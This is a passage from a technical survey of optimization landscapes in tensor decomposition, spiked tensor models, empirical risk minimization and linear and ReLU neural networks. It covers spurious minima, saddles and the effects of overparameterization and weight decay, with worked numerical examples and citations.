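The reason is that a power step hardly moves x. The step rescales the vector Σ(aᵢ·x)³aᵢ to length 1. This vector has a part of length about 3n along x and a perpendicular part of length about √(15nd), so for d = 10,000 and n = 10 million, the step turns x by only 2.3 degrees. Wu and Zhou also prove that after any fixed number t of steps, the score is 3n + 20td, up to an error much smaller than d. In the example, each step raises the score by about 200,000, while the best first step would raise it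 by about 2 million.

Their theorem therefore does not contradict Ge and Ma's conjecture. Power iteration is gradient ascent with one particular step size, while the conjecture concerns the best step size and requires only reaching a certain score, not finding a component. The lower bound is also small. For n = d^1.8 it is d^0.2, which exceeds log d only when d is above roughly 330,000, and at most it approaches d^(1/3).

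In experiments with up to 1,000 steps, Wu and Zhou found that power iteration from a random start usually succeeds when n is below about d² and fails above it. Sum-of-squares methods have proven guarantees in the same range. Wu and Zhou believe that power iteration converges in polynomially many steps in this range, but they could prove only that the score rises during the first few steps. Nobody appears to have determined since then which local maxima lie below the level or whether a random start avoids them. For orthogonal tensors, however, Siu's formulas cover every level.

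### Components that are far from perpendicular

Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the maxima of f lie close to the components. If the components were strongly correlated, f would have its maxima away from them.

Take two unit vectors in the plane at an angle θ₀, and let ψ be the angle between x and the line halfway between them. Then

f = ¾ + cos θ₀ cos 2ψ + ¼ cos 2θ₀ cos 4ψ.

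When the angle θ₀ between the two components is 70 degrees, the objective has two maxima, each 3.3 degrees from one component and shifted toward the other. Below 60 degrees they merge into a single maximum at the midpoint. At 45 degrees the objective is 1.46 at the midpoint and 1.25 at the components, so even an optimiser that finds the global maximum would return a vector that is not a component.

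The objective that Kileel and colleagues analysed corrects this. For a fourth-order tensor, they rearrange T into a d²×d² matrix and find its column space, which is the span of the matrices a₁a₁ᵀ, …, aₙaₙᵀ. The objective F(x) is the squared length of the projection of xxᵀ onto this space. Its maximum is 1, which it reaches only if xxᵀ lies in the space. As long as there are not too many components, and apart from exceptional cases, this happens only when x is a component or its negative. In the 45-degree example, F is 1 at both components and 0.97 at the midpoint.

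Even when the global maxima are the components, the objective can still have other local maxima. For exact tensors, Kileel and colleagues prove that every second-order stationary point with F above zero is a component, provided that the components satisfy a condition on their correlations. For fourth-order tensors, the condition is that Σ(aᵢ·x)² is at most 61/60 for every unit vector x. Two components meet this only if the angle between them is at least 89 degrees. The theorem therefore does not cover the 45-degree example, although the objective works there.

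For random overcomplete tensors of order four, the guarantees allow nearly d² components but again exclude points with low objective values. If the tensor contains noise, spurious local maxima with low values exist, but the algorithm discards any low-value result and restarts from a new random point.

### Fitting all the components at once

The squared reconstruction error ‖Σwᵢ⊗wᵢ⊗wᵢ − T‖² has more serious obstacles. *Symmetry Breaking in Symmetric Tensor Decomposition* (2021) finds that objectives of this kind have families of spurious minima with only part of the symmetry of a global solution, which stays the same if we relabel the components and the candidates together.

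In *Symmetry & Critical Points for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition Problems*, Yossi Arjevani and Gal Vinograd compute several families of stationary points exactly for third-order tensors with d perpendicular components. Two of these families show how an optimization run can stall close to the end.

- Suppose that d − 1 candidates equal components and the last candidate is zero. The loss is 1, and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Changing the last candidate to te, where e is the missing component, lowers the loss by 2t³ − t⁶, so this point is a third-order saddle. An algorithm that stops here reports a decomposition with one component missing.
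- Suppose that d − 2 candidates equal components and the last two both equal half the sum of the two missing components. The loss is 1.5, and only two of the d² eigenvalues of the Hessian are negative. For d = 100 that is two out of 10,000.

Fitting a tensor with more terms than it has components may help, as extra columns can for matrices. Suppose a third-order tensor has r components, with r much smaller than the dimension. Then on the order of r² terms are enough for alternating least squares, which solves for one set of vectors at a time, to reach a global optimum from a random start with high probability. The smallest sufficient number of terms is an open question, and *VALG* (2026), a paper about an AI system for research in machine-learning theory, includes it among its test problems.

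### Spurious minima that gradient flow avoids

Ge and Ma proved that a region contains no bad maxima. In a simpler random model, researchers have studied what happens where bad optima exist.

The spiked tensor model has a single component, the signal, plus Gaussian noise in every entry. *The landscape of the spiked tensor model* (2017) uses the Kac–Rice formula to show that the expected number of local maxima nearly perpendicular to the signal grows exponentially with the dimension. An algorithm that starts outside the region containing these maxima can reach a good maximum, but a random start falls outside it only if the signal is about as strong as randomly initialized power iteration needs.

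A large expected count is weaker evidence than a small one, because a few rare tensors with very many maxima can produce it.

Adding a noisy matrix that contains the same signal makes the problem easier. In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019) counted the minima of the resulting loss with the Kac–Rice formula. Gradient flow found the signal even at some noise levels where exponentially many spurious minima are expected. It also slowed down drastically at some noise levels where there are no spurious minima.

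Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, explain how gradient flow avoids the minima. Let s be the strength of the signal in the matrix relative to its noise variance, p the order of the tensor and Δ its noise variance. Gradient flow succeeds from a random start if

s² − s > (p − 1)/Δ.

For p = 3 and Δ = 1, this means s > 2. At s = 2.7 there are no spurious minima. At s = 2.3 there are exponentially many, but gradient flow still succeeds. At s = 1.9 gradient flow fails.

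At stationary points perpendicular to the signal, the eigenvalues of the Hessian fill the interval from t − 2 to t + 2, up to a common scale, where t is larger at points with lower loss. Minima therefore have t ≥ 2. Descent from a random start reaches the minima with the highest loss, where t = 2 and the lowest curvature is zero. The signal adds a term of size θ = s/√(s + (p − 1)/Δ) to the Hessian, which lowers the curvature in the signal's direction.

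When θ is below 1, this term does not visibly change the eigenvalues. When θ exceeds 1, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and moves to t − θ − 1/θ. At s = 2.3, θ is 1.11 and this eigenvalue is t − 2.011, so the minima at t = 2 have become saddles from which the objective decreases toward the signal. Lower minima with t above 2.011 are still minima, but a random start almost never lands in their basins.

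The formula for the threshold rests on arguments from theoretical physics and agrees with numerical solutions, but it has not been rigorously proved. It also suggests caution about Ge and Ma's conjecture. Relative to any one component of an overcomplete tensor, the other components act much like noise, and in a noisy landscape a search from a random start may stall at a height determined by the noise.

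Changing the algorithm can also help. *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (2025) recovers the signal of a spiked tensor without a special starting point, by using more parameters than the signal requires.

### Counting minima when the randomness comes from data

In spiked models the noise is Gaussian, so the Hessian is a well-understood random matrix. A training loss is a sum over data points, and its Hessian is more complicated, as in Ge and Ma's problem. Two papers from February 2026 extend the Kac–Rice method to such losses when the number of samples is a fixed multiple of the dimension d.

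In *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026) study phase retrieval with a smooth loss. They find that above a finite number of measurements per dimension, the expected number of spurious minima is no longer exponentially large. Gradient descent succeeds with fewer measurements because, as in the spiked model, the typical minima have already become saddles with a descent direction toward the signal.

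Their simulations in 512 dimensions support this. The predictions closely match the losses and Hessian eigenvalues at the points where gradient descent got stuck, as well as the number of measurements at which it begins to succeed from a start uncorrelated with the signal. The agreement is less exact for starts that already overlap with the signal. Maillard and colleagues derive their results at the level of rigour usual in physics.

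In *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, Montanari and Saeed (2026) bound the exponential growth rate of the expected number of local minima for models whose prediction depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. Above a constant number of samples per dimension, the rate is negative for every kind of minimum except one, so by Markov's inequality all local minima have nearly the same statistical properties, including estimation error. Earlier general results needed on the order of d log d samples in d dimensions. Montanari and Saeed expect that there is only one minimum, but the theorem does not show this.

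They tested the prediction on robust regression with a loss that levels off for large errors, so that outliers count for little. In 200 dimensions, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each data set. With enough samples per dimension, all the runs on a data set ended at the same point, but with fewer they ended at very different points. The change occurred with fewer samples than the theorem requires, and Montanari and Saeed have conjectured exactly where it occurs.

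## Neural networks: where the matrix arguments reach and where they end

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then usually applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A linear network leaves out the nonlinear functions, so for an input x it computes W_L⋯W₂W₁x. This output is linear in x, but the training objective is still nonconvex because the weight matrices multiply one another. With two matrices, training is a low-rank factorisation problem, and the matrix arguments apply almost unchanged.

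### Linear networks

Let the columns of X be the training inputs and the columns of Y the desired outputs. The squared loss is ½‖W_L⋯W₁X − Y‖². The matrix Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ corresponds to the matrix M in PCA. Its entries are, up to scaling, the second moments of the best linear predictions of Y.

Baldi and Hornik's 1989 theorem covers two weight matrices. As Kawaguchi (2016) restates it in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, every local minimum is global under these conditions:

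- XXᵀ and XYᵀ are invertible.
- Σ has distinct eigenvalues.
- Inputs and outputs have the same dimension, and the hidden layer is narrower.

Baldi and Hornik conjectured that the same holds for deeper networks. Kawaguchi proved this for any number of layers of any width, if XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, Σ has distinct eigenvalues and there are no more outputs than inputs. Under these conditions, every stationary point that is not a global minimum is a saddle.

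Later proofs are simpler or more general. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) shows that every local minimum of a deep linear network corresponds to a local minimum of the shallow problem, in which a single matrix of limited rank replaces the product. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) replaces the squared error with any differentiable convex loss, provided that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or output layer. The loss must be differentiable because convex losses with kinks can produce spurious minima.

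### Saddles without negative curvature

The smallest linear networks have one weight per layer. With two layers, weights a and b, and target 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradient is zero at the origin, and the Hessian there has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0) and eigenvalues 1 and −1. The origin is therefore a strict saddle, and the loss falls along (1, 1).

With three layers the loss is ½(abc − 1)² and its gradient is (abc − 1)(bc, ac, ab). The stationary points are the global minima, where abc = 1, and the points where at least two weights are zero. At (a, 0, 0) the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is −|a|, which tends to zero with a, and at the origin the whole Hessian is zero. The origin is not a local minimum, because the loss at (t, t, t) is ½ − t³ + ½t⁶, which is below ½ for small positive t. This decrease is third order, so it does not appear in the Hessian.

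The escape theorems for perturbed gradient descent do not guarantee that it leaves the origin, because the origin is a second-order stationary point, even though the nearest minimum is √3 away.

Gradient flow also takes much longer to leave the neighbourhood of the origin in deeper networks. If all the weights equal a small number u, gradient flow increases u at a rate of about u with two layers, u² with three and u³ with four. Growing from 0.001 to ½ takes about 6 units of time with two layers, 1,000 with three and 500,000 with four.

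Kawaguchi shows that, in general, every saddle is strict with one hidden layer, but some saddles have no negative curvature with two or more. A saddle is strict if the product of all the matrices except the first and last has the largest rank that the narrowest hidden layer allows. In the three-weight example, this condition is b ≠ 0.

### What weight decay changes

Practitioners often add a penalty on the squared size of the weights, called weight decay. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, study the loss

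‖M − W_L⋯W₁‖² + (λ/L) Σ‖Wᵢ‖².

When M = 1 and each layer has one weight, the Hessian of the two-layer objective at the origin has eigenvalues λ − 2 and λ + 2, so the origin remains a strict saddle as long as λ is below 2. With three layers, the penalty is the only source of curvature at the origin, and all three eigenvalues are 2λ/3. Any amount of weight decay therefore turns the flat saddle into a local minimum.

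For three layers and λ = 0.3, there are nine stationary points:

| Stationary points | Size of each weight | Loss | Smallest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Four saddles | 0.10 | 1.001 | −0.2 |
| Four global minima | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.4 |

All the saddles are now strict, but the origin is a spurious minimum. Gradient descent that starts with weights well below 0.1 shrinks them to zero.

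*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) classifies the stationary points for matrices of any size and proves that none is a local maximum. According to Kamber and Parhi, it also gives the exact condition on the penalty under which every stationary point is a local minimum or a strict saddle. The example shows that such a landscape can still have spurious minima.

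Kamber and Parhi show that for almost every M, all global minima have the same product W_L⋯W₁, and each layer has the same Frobenius norm at all of them. The product has the same singular vectors as M, but each singular value is either smaller or zero. In the three-layer example, the threshold is λ ≈ 1.19, where the products ½ and 0 both minimize the objective. For larger λ, the best network always outputs zero.

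Weight decay also removes the differences in curvature that arise when one factor grows and another shrinks. When every layer has one weight, the Hessian has the same eigenvalues at all global minima. In the example, these eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.4 and about 5.

### Units that permute but do not rotate

A linear network has the factor rotations of the matrix problems, because (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁) = W₂W₁ for every orthogonal R. A nonlinear function between the layers usually destroys this symmetry. One exception is a network that sums the squares of its hidden units, each of which computes uᵢ·x. Its output is

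Σ(uᵢ·x)² = xᵀUUᵀx = ⟨xxᵀ, UUᵀ⟩,

so training it is matrix sensing with the weight matrices xxᵀ. Ma notes that linear algebra gives relatively strong results for such networks.

The most common nonlinear function is the ReLU, max(0, z). The network max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), whose weight vectors are e₁ and e₂, outputs 1 for the input (1, 0). Rotating both weight vectors by 45 degrees changes the output to 0.71. Reordering the units does not change the output, so a network with k different units has k! equivalent copies, or 720 for k = 6. These copies are isolated from one another, and the aligned proof fails for the same reason as in tensor decomposition.

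The landscape could still be benign for another reason, as it is for orthogonal tensors. Luo, Wu and Lee (2018), in *No spurious local minima in a two hidden unit Relu network*, proved that all local minima are global for two hidden units.

### Spurious minima in ReLU networks

For larger networks, Safran and Shamir (2017) disproved the general statement in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They let one network, the teacher, generate the target Σ max(0, vᵢ·x) from k perpendicular unit vectors vᵢ. A student network of the same form with n units learns to match it. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is half the expected squared error. It has an exact formula, because

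E[max(0, w·x) max(0, v·x)] = ‖w‖‖v‖(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π),

where θ is the angle between w and v. The results therefore do not depend on having too little data.

For each pair of k and n up to 20, the table gives the share of 1,000 gradient descent runs, each from a random starting point, that ended at a spurious minimum.

| Teacher units k | n = k | n = k + 1 | n = k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
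| 6 | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0 |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0 |

Gradient descent only comes close to a stationary point, so a proof has to show that a true minimum lies nearby. Suppose that at the final point the gradient has length at most ε, all curvatures are at least c, and B bounds the third derivatives. At distance t, the loss is then higher than at the final point by at least

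½ct² − εt − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this is positive everywhere on some small sphere around the point, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. Safran and Shamir checked these bounds by computer, using arithmetic whose digits are guaranteed correct, and so proved that spurious minima exist for every n = k from 6 to 20. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so spurious minima also exist for nearly all random teachers of these sizes.

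The minimum for k = 6 shows how a network gets stuck. One student unit should be e₁, but its weight vector is (−0.60, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22), which points away from e₁. The other five units are close to e₂, …, e₆, but each also has a component of 0.31 along e₁, which partly makes up for the missing unit. Any small change to these weights increases the loss.

The loss at this minimum is 0.025. Predicting the average target value for every input would give a loss of about 1.02, so the loss at this minimum is roughly 98 percent lower. The example disproves the claim that all local minima are global but is consistent with the weaker claim that their loss is close to the global minimum.

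### What extra units do

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) proves that the loss is strongly convex around each global minimum when student and teacher have the same number of units. With one extra unit, the global minima form continuous families, because the student can split a unit v into cv and (1 − c)v for any c between 0 and 1 without changing the network's output. The paper also proves that neither convexity nor the PL condition holds near these minima, although the loss still behaves well in most directions. Extra units nevertheless make the global minima easier to reach.

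*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) examines why by replacing the weights with their inner products, for which gradient flow has exact equations. The spurious minima fall into families according to how many student units point away from their teacher units. The remaining units compensate, as in the example with k = 6. The table shows where runs from 10,000 random starts ended for a teacher with 17 units. With 18 student units, almost a fifth of the runs fall outside the table's rows.

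| Units pointing the wrong way | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0 |

Adding one unit to the student turns the minima in the family with a single wrong unit into saddles, and a small random push then excites the extra unit and lets the student escape. Families with two or more wrong units persist. In their minima, the extra unit is part of the arrangement rather than an idle addition to an old minimum, so checking whether old minima become saddles in a wider network would miss them.

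The success rate with two extra units is uncertain. Huang and colleagues compared training methods and found a rate of 77.5 percent for gradient descent, and 99.5 percent when the output weights were trained too.

In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved that the loss has a spurious local minimum for every student width from three upwards when the teacher has three units in the plane, with unit weight vectors at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. This disproves, for general teachers, Safran and Shamir's conjecture that there are no bad minima once the student is sufficiently wider than the teacher.

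They first proved that a student with three units has such a minimum. They then split one of its units into several that point in the same direction and divided its weight among them. The result is still a minimum if the loss rises when the copies turn apart, which depends on the sign of a certain curvature. Here the sign is positive, so the point remains a minimum for any number of copies. The theorem, which has been checked in the proof assistant Lean, does not establish how often gradient descent ends there.

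### Adding a linear connection

In the same paper, Zimmermann and colleagues prove that a small change to the network removes these minima. A ReLU has an even and an odd part, max(0, z) = ½|z| + ½z. For Gaussian inputs the two parts are uncorrelated, so the loss of a student with weights wᵢ and a teacher with weights vᵢ is

(loss of the networks with ½|z| in place of the ReLU) + ⅛‖Σwᵢ − Σvᵢ‖².

A change that improves the first term can worsen the second. A linear skip connection adds a trainable term b·x to the output. For any values of the other weights, some b makes the second term zero, leaving only the first. The first term does not change when a weight vector changes sign. If the teacher's directions are distinct and the widths are equal, the solutions are therefore copies of one solution under reordering and sign flips. An orthogonal tensor of even order has the same symmetry.

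The theorem assumes that the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane, that its output weights are positive, and that the student is at least as wide as the teacher. Under these assumptions, every local minimum where the student's output weights are nonnegative has zero loss.

1. At a local minimum, every student unit that contributes to the output has its weight vector in the teacher's plane.
2. Since signs do not matter, each unit corresponds to a line through the origin. At a spurious minimum, student and teacher lines would have to alternate around the circle, which requires equally many of each.
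3. If they do alternate, there is a direction of strictly negative curvature, so the point is not a minimum.

This replaces linear algebra with the order of points on a circle, which has no obvious counterpart in higher dimensions. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the planar assumption is unnecessary.

### Real data and deep networks

These results concern the expected loss, but practical training uses a finite data set. Suppose the data are the three points x = −1, 0, 1 with targets 1, 0, 1. The network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) fits them exactly. Now consider the network

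(1/15) max(0, x + 5) + (1/15) max(0, 5 − x),

which outputs 2/3 at all three points and has a loss of 1/3. Both units are active at every data point and stay active after any small change of the weights. On the data, the network therefore remains a straight line, and the constant 2/3 is the best straight-line fit. This is a spurious local minimum, and replacing 5 by 6 and 15 by 18 gives another.

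*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* proves that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have infinitely many spurious local minima for almost all practical data sets.

A weaker guarantee covers some deep nonlinear networks. Shamir's *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?* studies networks that add the input to the output of an arbitrarily deep nonlinear part and then apply a linear output layer. If the loss is convex and smooth in the network's output, no local minimum has a higher loss than the best linear predictor. The stuck network in the example has exactly the same loss as the best linear predictor.

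Kawaguchi also states that deep ReLU networks have no bad local minima, but under an assumption that real networks violate. A path from input to output is active when every unit along it is active. Kawaguchi assumes that each path is active at random with the same probability, independently of the input and the weights. Averaging over this randomness turns the network into a linear one. In a real network, the input and the weights determine which paths are active.

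Kawaguchi describes an earlier analysis by Choromanska and co-authors that used seven assumptions of this kind. These assumptions reduced the loss to a random tensor evaluated on a sphere, whose local minima become exponentially rarer above a certain loss value. The training targets no longer appear in this loss.

Liu and colleagues use a PL-type inequality that holds near the starting point to show that very wide networks reach zero training error. Ma explains that such a network is nearly linear in its weights while they stay near their starting values. In practice, the weights usually move further. These networks also have more weights than training examples, so zero training error does not guarantee good predictions on new data.

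Ma presents as a hypothesis the idea that all or most local minima of practical objectives are nearly global, and it remains a hypothesis after the newer results. The 2026 theorems and experiments on width cover networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and targets generated by a network of the same kind. Zimmermann and colleagues leave open how a linear skip connection affects the landscape of a deep network. For practical deep nonlinear networks, the theorems support only narrower claims, such as Shamir's comparison with linear predictors and convergence to zero training error at extreme width from a suitable random start.
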